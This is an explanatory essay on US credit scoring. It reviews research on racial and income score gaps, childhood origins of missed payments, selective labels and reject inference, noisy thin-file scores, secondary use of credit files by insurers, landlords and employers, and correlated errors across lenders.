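Initial refusals of credit don't seem to be the main cause of the gap in scores between Black and White Americans. By age 30, 94% of Black Americans have a credit file, a slightly higher share than in the population as a whole. They have about 10 accounts on average, compared with 11 for White Americans. The type and age of a person's first account explain only about 1% of the gap. Being an authorized user on someone else's card, often a parent's, explains up to 12%. Missed payments and related problems explain a further 65%.

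At age 30, 73% of Black Americans had fallen at least 90 days behind on some account in the previous four years, compared with 50% of Hispanic, 36% of White and 20% of Asian Americans. The most common problem was an unpaid phone, television or utility bill that had gone to collections. Black 30-year-olds who owed money on such bills owed an average of $984.

Missed phone and utility bills are hard to explain by low scores alone. Phone and utility companies generally offer standard terms, so a low score can't have raised these bills the way it raised the cost of Marcus's car loan. Many people also fall behind in their early twenties, before they have borrowed much.

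### Two kinds of bias in opposite directions

Bakker and colleagues also tested the scores for calibration. Among people with a score of 650 in 2016, 61% of Black borrowers fell 90 days behind within four years, compared with 47% of White and 39% of Asian borrowers. At the same score, 54% of people whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income fell that far behind, compared with 43% of those whose parents were in the top fifth. The scores therefore understate the differences between groups in missed payments. If scorers took race into account and repayment stayed the same, the score gap between Black and White Americans would grow from about 100 points to about 130.

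Earlier studies disagreed on this point. VantageScore found no such bias in 2022, but it had inferred people's race from the makeup of their ZIP code. When Bakker and colleagues used the same method, the bias largely disappeared from their data too, so the method probably explains most of the disagreement. Blattner and Nelson found no such bias among mortgage applicants, perhaps because mortgage lenders screen people on more than their scores.

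Self-fulfilling default probably doesn't explain the miscalibration. The gap was even larger in percentage terms among people with no late payments on their reports. These people resemble the borrowers with clean records in Duarte and Fonseca's study, whose scores didn't affect whether they defaulted.

Bakker and colleagues found a bias in the other direction when they looked at error-rate balance. Among people who did not fall 90 days behind between 2016 and 2020, Black borrowers had started with scores 75 points lower on average than White borrowers. Among those who did fall behind, the difference was 39 points. Jeff Horwich called the two results "conflicting forms of bias" in the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (2026). A lender with a single cutoff would turn away a larger share of reliable Black borrowers than of reliable White borrowers. The reliable Black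 borrowers it accepted would often pay higher rates than equally reliable White borrowers, which is when a self-fulfilling default can happen.

### The case for childhood origins

Early missed payments may drive the gaps in scores, and money only partly explains those missed payments. Bakker and colleagues estimate that income and wealth together explain at most 10 to 35% of the gaps in missed payments by race, family income and hometown. Among people who earned more than $300,000 every year from 2004 to 2008, Black borrowers were still 37 percentage points more likely to fall behind than White borrowers.

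The researchers then looked at people whose parents had moved from one county to another. If residents of the new county were 10 percentage points less likely to miss payments than residents of the old one, each year a child spent growing up there reduced the child's chance of falling behind as an adult by about 0.2 points. Moves before the child was born or after about age 25 made no difference.

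Families who move while their children are young might differ from those who move later, so Bakker and colleagues compared siblings, who have the same parents but were different ages when the family moved. The younger sibling, who spent more of childhood in the better county, was less likely to miss payments. The estimates imply that childhood exposure accounts for about 52% of the differences between hometowns, and that at most about a tenth of that effect works through higher adult income.

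The causes are less clear. People's answers to standard questions about inflation, interest and investment risk explain little of the gaps. Bakker and colleagues think children may learn local habits and strategies for handling money. For example, growing up where many people fall behind on car loans increases a person's chance of falling behind on car loans in particular. They describe this explanation as suggestive.

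### What this leaves open about loops

The evidence makes it hard to argue that lenders' scoring decisions in adulthood created most of the initial gap, but it is much less informative about what happens afterwards. An unpaid phone bill at 22 can put a derogatory mark on someone's file, and people with such marks are the group in which Duarte and Fonseca found self-fulfilling defaults. The score makes it harder to leave that group, even if childhood explains how many people enter it.

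The persistence of the gaps is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Bakker and colleagues sorted people in their twenties into five groups by score and followed them for 12 years. The difference between the second and fourth groups shrank only from 134 points to 122. Late payments disappear from a credit report after seven years, so the early ones can't have directly kept scores low for all 12 years. People must have had new problems, either because their circumstances and habits stayed the same or because their earlier scores had made borrowing more expensive. In discussion slides for *Credit Access in the United States*, Bogan asked whether the gaps persist because of initial conditions or because the market amplifies them.

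Models don't settle the question either. *Credit Scores and Inequality Across the Life Cycle* (2026) reproduces the observed pattern of scores rising and spreading out with age, using a simple model in which lenders lack information about borrowers. Scores can spread out as lenders learn about differences that already existed, so a widening distribution isn't enough to identify a reinforcing loop.

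The study of families who moved can't separate these explanations. Scoring formulas are national, so a person who misses a bill faces much the same consequences after moving to another county. If childhood makes a first missed payment more likely, and the resulting low score makes later ones more likely, the estimated effect of childhood can include both effects.

Lenders may also have influenced the childhood environment. In the study, parents' credit scores explain about 37% of the gap in missed payments between Black and White Americans, more than people's own income does. Some parents may have had low scores partly because lenders had charged them more. Bakker and colleagues suggest that financial habits can be a response to the institutions people grow up with. They mention the failure of the Freedman's Savings Bank, which served formerly enslaved people, as a shock that may have had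 effects for generations.

Some of the gap in scores also comes from credit limits, as it does for Denise and Paula. Black and White cardholders owe roughly similar amounts, but Black cardholders have lower limits, even when the two groups have similar incomes and past repayment. Black cardholders' average utilization was 46% in 2020, compared with 29% for White cardholders. Higher utilization lowers their scores whether or not it causes any defaults.

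The two bodies of evidence are also in tension, because self-fulfilling default is supposed to work largely through money, yet money explains little of the gaps. Bakker and colleagues cite a trial in which people received $1,000 a month for three years with no significant effect on missed payments. Marcus's higher interest rate cost him only $96 a month. Both findings could still hold if low scores cause default mainly by leading lenders to refuse credit that people need to get through an emergency. They could also both hold if only a small group of borrowers is very sensitive to higher payments. Neither study tests these possibilities.

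Bakker and colleagues conclude that changing the scoring system is unlikely to close the gaps in access to credit, because scores already understate the differences in future missed payments. This assumes that the scoring system doesn't affect those missed payments. If scores cause some of them, a different system could reduce them. The researchers acknowledge that their bias tests would measure something different if scores affect repayment, and they leave the question for future work.

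Among young adults, the gap in missed payments between Black and White borrowers was 37 percentage points overall and 21 points among people with the same credit score. If a low score harms both groups equally, differences in current scores can account for at most the other 16 points. As a rough estimate, about two of those points would be self-fulfilling at Duarte and Fonseca's minimum share of 13%, and eight if the true share were half.

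Their minimum applies only to people with derogatory marks, so two points may be too high for the population as a whole. The calculation also ignores earlier scores, which could make the minimum too low, because two people who both have a score of 650 today may have paid very different interest rates over the previous ten years.

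## What does a lender fail to learn about the people it refuses?

The card issuer that refused Denise at 24 never found out whether she would have paid her bills. Its records have selective labels, meaning that the outcome a model learns to predict (the label) is recorded only for people the issuer accepted. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use bail as an example, because a court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, release can also depend on whether the defendant pays the bail, so some outcomes are probably missing because people couldn't afford it.

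The repayment outcomes a lender never sees can far outnumber those it observes. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from the online lender Lending Club on 53,698 accepted applications and 536,459 rejected ones. The lender could observe repayment for about 9% of all applications.

### Retraining on approved borrowers

Suppose a lender's model estimates that applicants with less than two years of credit history have a 25% risk of default, when their true risk is 10%. The lender refuses anyone above 20%. A year later, its analysts retrain the model on the new loans. None of those borrowers has a short history, so the analysts can't tell from the data that 25% is too high. The new model can only extrapolate from people with longer histories, and its estimate for people with short ones will be right only by luck. *Performative Prediction with Selective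 Labels* (2026), which studies predictions that alter the outcomes they predict, calls training on accepted people alone a "naive solution".

Statisticians have standard corrections for unrepresentative samples, but De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these often fail here, even if the decision-maker used only recorded information. One reason is that a lender may refuse every applicant of a certain kind, and so have no repayment records from them to reweight. A pollster who reaches too few young people can give each one's answers more weight, but that doesn't work if the pollster reaches none.

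The error can also go in the opposite direction if a lender uses information that isn't recorded in the data. Suppose 100 applicants have identical credit files, and a loan officer asks each of them about savings. She approves the 40 who have some, and 36 of them repay. Of the 60 she refuses, 36 would have repaid. A model based on the approved borrowers would predict a 10% default rate for everyone with that file, but 28% of the 100 applicants would default if they all received loans. If the lender replaced the loan officer with this model, it would approve many people who were riskier than predicted.

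Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that approved applicants, observed their repayment, retrained its model and repeated this 500 times. The model improved as the number of loans grew, but it never caught up with one trained on every applicant's outcomes. The default rate among the applicants it would approve averaged about six percentage points higher. Tests on past borrowers would also have led the lender to expect a default rate of about 1%, but the rate in a representative sample of new applicants was 21%.

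### Why only one kind of mistake corrects itself

A lender that wrongly judges a group to be too risky makes no loans to it, so it sees no losses that would reveal the mistake. It does find out when it has wrongly judged a group to be safe, because it loses money on the loans.

Suppose a lender needs at least 80% of borrowers to repay. It knows nothing about a certain group, so it makes ten trial loans and continues only if at least eight people repay. In truth, 90% of the group would repay. The chance of three or more defaults is:

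1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸) = 1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194) ≈ 0.07

There is a 7% chance that bad luck leads the lender to stop lending to a group whose true repayment rate is 90%. The lender then gets no new data on the group, so its records will always show a repayment rate of 70% or less.

A group in which only 70% would repay has a 38% chance of passing the same trial, so this mistake is initially much more likely. But the lender keeps lending to a group that passes, and after another 100 loans there is only about a 2% chance that the group's full record still shows at least 80% repayment.

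A longer trial makes the lasting mistake rare. With 100 loans, the lender would wrongly reject the 90% group only if 21 or more people defaulted, which has a probability of about 0.08%. However, this works only if the lender keeps lending after a bad start. Of the groups that fail after ten loans, about 99% would have passed if the lender had made 90 more. A lender that has just seen three defaults in ten loans would expect to lose money on those 90, although it could still make some of them to learn more about the group.

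The example leaves out other lenders. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that decision-makers often apply different rules to similar people, so one may observe outcomes that another misses. Credit bureaus make it possible to share these outcomes on a large scale. The issuer that refused Denise didn't see how she would have handled its card, but the bureau could see how she handled the card she already had. The problem is therefore worst for people who have few accounts with any lender.

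### Thin files and noisy scores

A thin file contains little information for calculating a credit score, but definitions of "thin" vary. Albanesi and Vamossy count a file as thin if it covers less than ten years or includes fewer than three types of credit. By that standard, 93% of people in the lowest fifth by income have thin files, compared with 39% of everyone else. The figures are 89% for people under 30 and 39% for everyone older.

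Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much this matters for mortgage applicants. They also faced the problem of selective labels, because a rejected applicant has no mortgage to default on. They instead checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan over the next two years. More than 90% of the applicants had a loan of some kind on their credit report.

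The VantageScore 3.0 credit score was less accurate for disadvantaged applicants, with an AUC 7% lower for minority applicants than for others and 9% lower for the lowest-income quarter than for everyone else. Its AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two.

Blattner and Nelson also built a model of mortgage lending and used it to estimate that the typical error (standard deviation) in minority applicants' scores is 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. These errors can raise or lower a score, and whether they help as many people as they hurt depends on where the lender sets its cutoff.

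In their model, a lender that knows a score is noisy relies less on it and more on the average for similar applicants:

best estimate = group average + *w* × (score − group average)

*w* = variation in true reliability ÷ (variation in true reliability + variation in errors)

Here "variation" means the standard deviation squared. Suppose two groups both average 640, true reliability has a standard deviation of 50 points in each, and the lender approves anyone whose best estimate is at least 670. The scores have a typical error of 25 points in the first group and 55 in the second, so *w* is 0.80 for the first and 0.45 for the second. If one applicant from each group scores 690, their best estimates are 680 and 663. The lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second, though their scores and their groups' averages are the same.

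In both groups, 27% of people truly belong above the 670 cutoff, but the lender approves 25% of the first group and 19% of the second. Noise lowers approvals because it moves the best estimates toward the average, which is below the cutoff. If the average were above the cutoff, noise would raise approvals.

Noise may also help explain why Black borrowers in Bakker and colleagues' data defaulted more often than White borrowers with the same score. In simulations, Blattner and Nelson found that noise alone can produce this pattern when the groups' underlying risks differ. If two people both score 650, but one belongs to a group averaging 620 and the other to a group averaging 720, a score without noise would probably be below 650 for the first person and above 650 for the second.

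Blattner and Nelson then estimated what would happen if credit scores were equally precise for everyone and people's actual default risk stayed the same. At baseline, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. Equal precision would raise minority approvals by eight percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from fewer mistaken refusals.

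For low-income applicants, approvals would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders with better information would also turn down people they had been approving by mistake. That estimate is less certain because the natural experiment behind it had a weaker effect on lending to low-income borrowers. Both figures also depend on the assumption that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are and adjust for it.

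### Could a better formula solve the problem?

A scoring model may be less accurate for minority borrowers because analysts fit it mainly to other people. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building models from the credit reports of about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 items from each report. They fitted a separate model for each group, then a single model that weighted the groups equally. Neither approach narrowed the accuracy gap much, even with machine learning. The same items predicted default in similar ways in every group, so fitting separate models made little difference.

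About half of the gap in accuracy arose because disadvantaged applicants more often had short files, past defaults or little variety in their accounts. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. A first default may be harder to foresee for people with unstable incomes, but the evidence is only suggestive. Adding records of payday loans didn't help.

Albanesi and Vamossy are more optimistic. Their machine-learning model raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.86 for the lowest-income fifth. It rose from 0.80 to 0.88 for minority consumers and from 0.86 to 0.91 for non-minority consumers, which halved the gap between those two groups. Low-income people who did not later default would move up about six percentiles in the ranking, or roughly 33 points. The model gives less weight than the conventional score to length of history, credit mix and new credit, all of which count against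 people with thin files.

The two studies examined different people. Albanesi and Vamossy included everyone with a credit file, including people already behind on their debts. A person who was 90 days behind in one quarter had an 85% chance of still being behind in the next, so their "default" was fairly easy to predict. Low-income consumers were far more likely to have a delinquency on file, so some of the gain for them may come from sorting delinquent borrowers better. Blattner and Nelson's mortgage applicants were probably harder to tell apart.

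The result for minority consumers is weaker than the one for low-income consumers. In their main sample, Albanesi and Vamossy counted people as minority if they lived in a ZIP code where most residents were Black or Hispanic. Bakker and colleagues had found that inferring race from ZIP codes can hide differences between groups. When Albanesi and Vamossy used the race recorded in mortgage data, minority borrowers lost about one percentile under the new model, even if they didn't default. Albanesi and Vamossy's explanation is that people with mortgages already benefit from the weight that conventional scores put on credit mix.

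A better formula therefore seems likely to help many low-income people with thin files, but there is less reason to expect it to help minority mortgage borrowers. No formula can use payments that people never had the chance to make. New kinds of information might help more. *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* found that purchases through a delivery app in Mexico helped predict repayment among people with no credit history. Yet fintech lenders, despite their promise to reach such people, still lend mainly to applicants with a credit history.

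### Immigrants with blank files

People who move to the United States as adults are a useful test because their credit files start out blank, however well they handled debt abroad. In *Immigration and Credit in America*, Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins (2025) identified about 344,000 immigrants in credit bureau data by finding people who received a Social Security number between the ages of 21 and 29.

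Most of the immigrants got a credit score within a few years. At age 30, their scores were on average 27 points higher than those of non-immigrants of the same age in the same ZIP code, and by 40 the difference was 33 points. Even so, their scores seem to have been slightly too low. Among people with the same score at 30, 27% of non-immigrants fell 90 days behind on payments by age 37, and the rate for immigrants was 1.4 percentage points lower. This fits Albanesi and Vamossy's finding that conventional scores put too much weight on the length of a person's credit history.

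By age 37, immigrants were as likely as non-immigrants to have had a credit card, but they were 13 percentage points less likely to have had a car loan and 7 points less likely to have had a mortgage. To see whether time in the country mattered, Cookson and colleagues compared immigrants of the same age who had arrived one year apart. Thirteen years later, the later arrivals were still 0.9 points less likely to have had a mortgage and 0.5 points less likely to have had a car loan.

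A blank credit file may delay larger loans, but it doesn't seem to shut people out of credit altogether. The researchers say their comparison can't establish cause. An immigrant who arrives a year later has also had a year less to save for a down payment. In their twenties, immigrants applied for more credit than non-immigrants, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain the gaps at that age. But they applied for slightly less in their thirties, and they had a more negative attitude toward car loans. The gaps remained among people still in the data in 2024, so emigration doesn't explain them.

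The study also leaves out immigrants who had no credit report by 2011, so it would miss people who never approached a lender, perhaps because they expected a refusal.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have behaved

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. In one version, called parceling, analysts sort refused applicants into bands by score. Suppose 20% of approved borrowers in a band defaulted. The analysts might assume that refused applicants in that band are one and a half times as risky, randomly label 30% of them as defaulters, and add them all to the training data as though they had received loans.

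Every version needs an assumption about people whose outcomes nobody saw. Kozodoi and colleagues could check how well the assumptions worked because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. The researchers trained a model with each method and tested it on this group.

| Method | Treatment of refused applicants | What has to be true | AUC |
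|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Train on approved borrowers only | Patterns among approved borrowers hold for everyone else | 0.798 |
| Assume the worst | Label them all as defaulters | None of them would have repaid | 0.668 |
| Hard cutoff | Label each one using a model trained on approved borrowers | That model is already accurate for refused applicants | 0.803 |
| Parceling | Label a chosen share of each score band as defaulters | The analysts guessed the extra risk correctly | 0.804 |
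| Reweighting | Give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble them | Recorded facts explain the refusals, and the lender approved some similar people | 0.804 |
| Heckman model | Model approval and default together, allowing for unrecorded facts | The assumed statistical link between approval and default is right | 0.803 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Label only those who are not too unlike approved borrowers and whose predicted risk is very high or very low | Those labels are mostly right | 0.817 |

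The gains were small. Only four of the nine methods the researchers tried did better overall than ignoring refused applicants. The researchers had developed the best one themselves, and some of them had worked at Monedo. If the lender approved the 20 to 40% of applicants who looked safest, this method would reduce the share of borrowers who fell three months behind on payments from about 24% to 22%.

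The random loans also give a rough idea of how often Monedo's refusals were mistaken. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell three months behind, compared with 39% of those the company had chosen. Monedo had historically approved 20 to 40% of applicants. If these figures were typical, 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have fallen that far behind. Most refusals were right by the lender's standard, but about one in six to one in four of the people refused would have paid. These were small, risky loans, and the proportion could be very different for mortgages.

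Blattner and Nelson found another way to observe people whom lenders would usually refuse. Regulators periodically examine whether American banks serve lower-income neighborhoods, and banks lend more freely there shortly before an examination. The extra refinancing loans show how borrowers just below the usual cutoff perform. Within two years, 6.9% of the minority borrowers and 6.3% of the others defaulted, so lenders don't appear to have held minority applicants to a stricter standard of risk. In each group they studied, these borrowers' default rate was one to six percentage points above the average borrower's. This suggests that many people just below the cutoff were only somewhat riskier than those above it, but it doesn't show how risky people far below it were.

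Kozodoi and colleagues think lenders would gain more from evaluating their models properly than from reject inference. Their method keeps refused applicants in the test data and uses an existing score to estimate each one's chance of default. It then randomly assigns each of them an outcome based on that chance, measures the model's accuracy, and repeats both steps until the average accuracy settles. On Monedo's data, its estimates of the AUC were typically off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 when they tested only on approved borrowers. They estimate that using the method to decide how many applicants to approve could raise profits by about 8%.

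This still requires a reasonable guess about the refused applicants. When refusals depended on facts nobody recorded, as with the loan officer who asked about savings, *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that reject inference rests entirely on expert judgment and that the lender can't test whether the resulting model is appropriate. Researchers can often get only a range of possible answers from such data, as in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026).

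## What happens when many institutions rely on the same record?

If one card issuer misjudges Denise, she can apply to another, but the second is more likely to make the same mistake if both consult the same credit file. Car insurers, landlords and employers also consult these files, or scores calculated from them, which is called secondary use. Rona-Tas argues that secondary use is harmful because it spreads errors in the file to decisions that have nothing to do with credit, and because a low score can then raise a person's living costs or lose her a job, which makes her debts harder to repay and lowers her next score.

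### How one error spreads

Some errors begin when a bureau matches a report to the wrong person. Matching is difficult because the United States has no national identity number and Americans often move. Rona-Tas estimates that 5 to 10% of files are "broken", meaning that they hold only part of one person's history or mix it with someone else's. His own Experian report listed nine versions of his name, and Experian had filed it under a wrong one. Other errors are omissions. Federal Reserve economists who examined 301,000 people's files in 2004 found that 19% of revolving accounts, such as credit cards, had no credit limit on record. The missing limits affected 46% of the people. Without the limit, utilization can't be calculated properly.

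In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, 21% of consumers found an error that led to a change in their file. These changes affected the credit scores of 13% of consumers and moved 5% into a lower-risk tier, enough to make a difference to their future borrowing. The figures are old, and because they count only errors that people noticed and disputed, they leave out mistakes in the borrower's favor.

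A large lender can tolerate such errors because they roughly cancel out. If it overcharges Denise by $500 and undercharges someone else by $500, it loses nothing, but Denise is still $500 poorer. Secondary use makes this worse for her, because each new user starts from the same faulty file:

user's rating = *w* × (true record + error in the file) + user's own mistake

An insurer and a landlord may choose different weights, *w*, and their own mistakes may help Denise with one and hurt her with the other. But a payment wrongly recorded as missed will generally count against her with both.

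### From a low score to a lower one

When Rona-Tas was writing in 2017, more than 90% of American car insurers used credit history, usually by turning it into a separate score that predicts claims. He suspects that this score partly measures poverty, because drivers without savings have to claim for small repairs that drivers with savings may pay for themselves to keep their premiums down.

Landlords may refuse an applicant with a poor credit file or ask for a larger deposit. Employers see the credit report but not the score. In a 2009 survey of 433 firms, 60% checked at least some applicants' credit and 13% did so for every opening. Yet Rona-Tas found only weak evidence, or none, that credit history predicts job performance.

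Secondary use adds a third equation to his pair describing scores and files. In simplified form, the chain is:

circumstances now = *d* × last score + other influences

file now = *b* × last score + *c* × circumstances now + other influences

score now = *a* × file now + error

"Circumstances" covers income, housing and insurance costs, with higher values meaning that a person is better off. The letter *d* stands for the effect of secondary uses on those circumstances, *c* for the effect of circumstances on the file, *b* for the effect of lenders' own decisions on the file, and *a* for the weight the scoring formula gives the file. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives:

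score now = *a*(*b* + *cd*) × last score + everything else

If only lenders used scores, *d* would be zero and the carryover from one score to the next would be *ab*. With the invented values *a* = 1, *b* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4, the carryover is 0.3 without secondary use and 0.5 with it. Suppose an error directly takes 40 points off Denise's score every time a bureau calculates it. Her score would eventually settle 57 points too low without secondary use (40 ÷ 0.7) and 80 points too low with it (40 ÷ 0.5). If the bureau then deleted the error, her next score would still be 17 points too low in the first case and 40 in the second.

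People can break this chain, as when a landlord overlooks a poor credit file or relatives help with a deposit. Rona-Tas worries more about a shorter route he calls "turbo performativity," where something an earlier score influenced becomes a direct input to the next one. In 2007, Equifax bought the payroll company TALX for $1.4 billion, and later sold lenders a product that combined credit history with income and wealth. If Denise lost a job because of an error in her file, that product could count the error twice, even if she never missed a payment. Rent could have a similar effect now that newer scores use rent payments. A landlord who charges more because of a low score makes a missed payment more likely, and may then report it.

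### Sweden's early deletions

The best evidence for any link in this chain comes from Sweden, where the credit bureau changed how long it kept records of missed payments. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) studied how the change affected employment. Until October 2003, the bureau deleted a default on December 31 of the third year after it happened. From then on, it deleted each one exactly three years after the default. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 was therefore flagged for about three years and eight months, while someone who defaulted in February 2001 was flagged for three years. The bureau made the change when it upgraded its computers and announced it only in March 2003, so nobody in either group could have planned a default around it.

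To separate the effect of the deletion from changes in the Swedish economy, Bos and colleagues also looked at people who had defaulted late in each year, for whom the new rule made little or no difference. They found that earlier deletion made people about three percentage points more likely to have a job in the year the flag disappeared. A smaller effect remained a year later. The effect was larger when the rule shortened a person's flag by more months.

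Earlier deletion also gave people better access to credit, which might have helped them look for work or get to it. Bos and colleagues think this partly explains the rise in employment, but that employers' credit checks mattered too. Access to credit improved both where unemployment was high and where it was low, but employment rose detectably only where unemployment was low. People also became less likely to work for themselves, although they could now borrow more easily to start a business. Landlords' credit checks may have kept some people from moving to find work, but the researchers calculate that this could explain at most a quarter of the effect.

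The gains went mainly to people who were out of work but had earned a wage in the previous three years. The researchers found no effect among people who had earned nothing in that time. Everyone in the study had borrowed from a pawnbroker, and the researchers left out anyone who defaulted again within 20 months, so the effect could differ for other borrowers. The study also compares defaulters with one another. Some of the jobs they gained may have come at the expense of other applicants.

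### When employers can't see the file

If employers' credit checks keep people out of work, banning the checks should help them find jobs. By 2016, ten US states, New York City and Chicago had restricted employers' use of credit reports, often with exceptions for jobs such as policing.

In *No More Credit Score* (2016), Clifford and Shoag found that bans on employer credit checks raised employment by 2.3 to 3.3% in neighborhoods with low credit scores. But employers began asking for more education and experience, and Black workers and people under 22 did relatively worse. In *Deleting a Signal* (2016), Bartik and Nelson found that the bans lowered Black job seekers' job-finding rate by roughly 7 to 15%. Black workers who were hired also became more likely to leave or lose their jobs.

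Bans can have this effect because a credit report can help an applicant whom an employer would otherwise doubt. Like a lender with a noisy score, an employer without the report relies more on the average for the applicant's group. Suppose an employer hires anyone whose expected reliability is at least 60 out of 100, and believes that one group averages 50 and another 62. Each group has an applicant whose own record suggests a reliability of 75. With a credit report, the employer gives each applicant's record a weight of 0.5, so the first applicant's estimate is 50 + 0.5 × 25 = 62.5, and she gets the job. Without the report, the weight falls to 0.3 and her estimate falls to 57.5, so she doesn't get the job, while the second applicant is hired either way.

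So a ban can help people with bad credit and still hurt a group in which bad credit is common, because that group also includes many people with good credit. This doesn't contradict the Swedish result, because the change there affected how long a default stayed on the report, and employers could still check everyone's credit.

The evidence for the whole chain is uneven. The Swedish evidence supports *d*, at least for jobs and defaults. For insurance and housing, the practice is well documented, but its effect on household finances is less clear. Duarte and Fonseca's work on self-fulfilling default supports the lending link, *b*, for people with derogatory marks. The link from circumstances back to the file, *c*, may have the weakest support. Losing a job could plausibly lead to missed payments, but in the trial that Bakker and colleagues cite, an extra $1,000 a month had no significant effect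 on missed payments. If that holds more widely, a higher insurance premium won't change a credit score much. None of these studies followed people through the whole loop, from a low score to a lost job to a lower score.

### Five lenders, one mistake

Lenders can also make the same mistakes because they use similar models, even if every credit file is accurate. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants who would repay. The chance that all five refuse such an applicant is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, if their errors are independent, and 10% if their errors are identical.

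Real lenders are probably somewhere in between. In the middle row of the table, one applicant in ten is hard to assess, and each lender has a 55% chance of misjudging her. For everyone else the chance is 5%, so each lender's overall error rate is still 10%.

| Lenders' errors | Sound applicants refused by all five | Unsound applicants approved by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001% | 41% |
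| Partly shared | 0.5% | 30% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

Errors that lenders only partly share still leave about 500 times as many sound applicants without a loan as independent errors do. But independent errors also let many more unsound applicants find a lender, which is a drawback of variety among lenders.

One lender's refusal can also influence the next lender's decision. In *Information disclosure and information acquisition in credit markets*, Siciliani and Eccles examine whether credit registers should record applications that didn't lead to a loan. Such a record can be informative, especially if the first lender was better at judging applicants. Suppose 80% of applicants are sound, and the first lender refuses 10% of the sound ones and 70% of the others. Only about 36% of the people it refuses are sound, so a second lender that learns of the refusal has good reason to be wary, and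 the sound applicants in that group will have trouble borrowing there too. American credit files show inquiries but not refusals, though a lender that sees many inquiries and few new accounts can guess that other lenders refused the applicant.

The clearest measurements of shared screening come from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that all used the screening company pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the company's models used the results to recommend them or not. If someone applied for another job within 330 days, pymetrics reused the stored results instead of having them replay the games, so different employers relied on the same record, much as lenders rely on the same credit file.

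The models rejected 4% of the people who applied for ten positions for all ten, more than chance would predict. The researchers estimated that an applicant would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, and the number of applicants whom every firm rejected was about what independent decisions would produce.

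Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the jobs they chose. Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model to check this, and found that each would have been recommended for at least one position. They didn't test whether the games predict job performance, so we can't tell from the study how many rejections were mistakes.

Screening tools can have this effect without being identical. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that use language models to rank résumés. Somewhat more applicants got no interview from any firm when the firms used models from the same company, or all used the newest models, than when they picked models at random.

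### Shared mistakes and interest rates

A sound borrower whom most lenders misjudge may still get a loan, but at a high interest rate. Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2026) model such a market in *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies*, and set out the mechanism in an earlier draft, *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (2025). Some borrowers are "opaque", meaning hard to assess, whether or not they would repay. A lender with better screening correctly judges everyone a less skilled lender does, plus some others, so the lenders' mistakes overlap. Borrowers apply at the lowest interest rate first and work upward until someone accepts them.

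The market then splits into three parts. Lenders with basic screening offer a single low rate and turn away sound borrowers who are hard to assess. More skilled lenders accept some of these at higher rates, which pay for the better screening. The remaining borrowers go to lenders who don't screen at all and charge the most. To break even, ignoring other costs, these lenders need:

interest rate = 1 ÷ (share of borrowers who repay) − 1

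The rate is 25% if 80% of the remaining borrowers repay and 43% if 70% do. A creditworthy borrower in this group pays the same rate because lenders can't tell her apart from the people who will default. If lenders make independent errors, the market doesn't split this way, and rates rise smoothly.

*Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* (Nordqvist, 2026 version) also finds that correlated errors can raise the average borrower's costs while lowering rates at each level of screening skill. This can happen if more people end up with the expensive lenders. For example, if 90% of borrowers pay 7% and the rest pay 26%, the average is 8.9%. If the rates fall to 6% and 25% but only 80% of borrowers get the lower one, the average rises to 9.8%.

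Better screening technology can help or hurt the borrowers who pay the most. In the 2025 draft, technology that makes opaque borrowers cheaper to assess lowers their rates, and the added competition also helps those who stay with the most expensive lenders. The effect of sharing data on borrowers who are already easy to assess depends on the skill of the lenders it brings in. Lenders with only basic skill mistakenly approve many borrowers who will default, which removes those borrowers from the expensive lenders' pool. Moderately skilled lenders take more of the sound borrowers, which raises the rate for everyone left behind.

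The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how much real lenders' errors overlap. In its basic version, everyone eventually gets a loan. It also assumes that sound borrowers repay at any interest rate, which rules out self-fulfilling default. If a 43% rate pushes some sound borrowers into default, shared mistakes could do more harm than the model implies.

### Is it worse when everyone refuses the same person?

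Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary refusals become morally objectionable when most lenders use the same model. Suppose one lender's model refuses people because of a quirk in its data unrelated to repayment. In their view, the lender has made a poor business decision but hasn't wronged the applicants, because it has no duty to them to pursue its own profits efficiently. If most lenders use the same model, though, those applicants lose access to something important in life, and an arbitrary rule can't justify that. This can happen even if the model treats groups fairly, because it can still misjudge the same individuals every time. As a remedy, they suggest choosing at random, for each decision, among several models that are about equally accurate.

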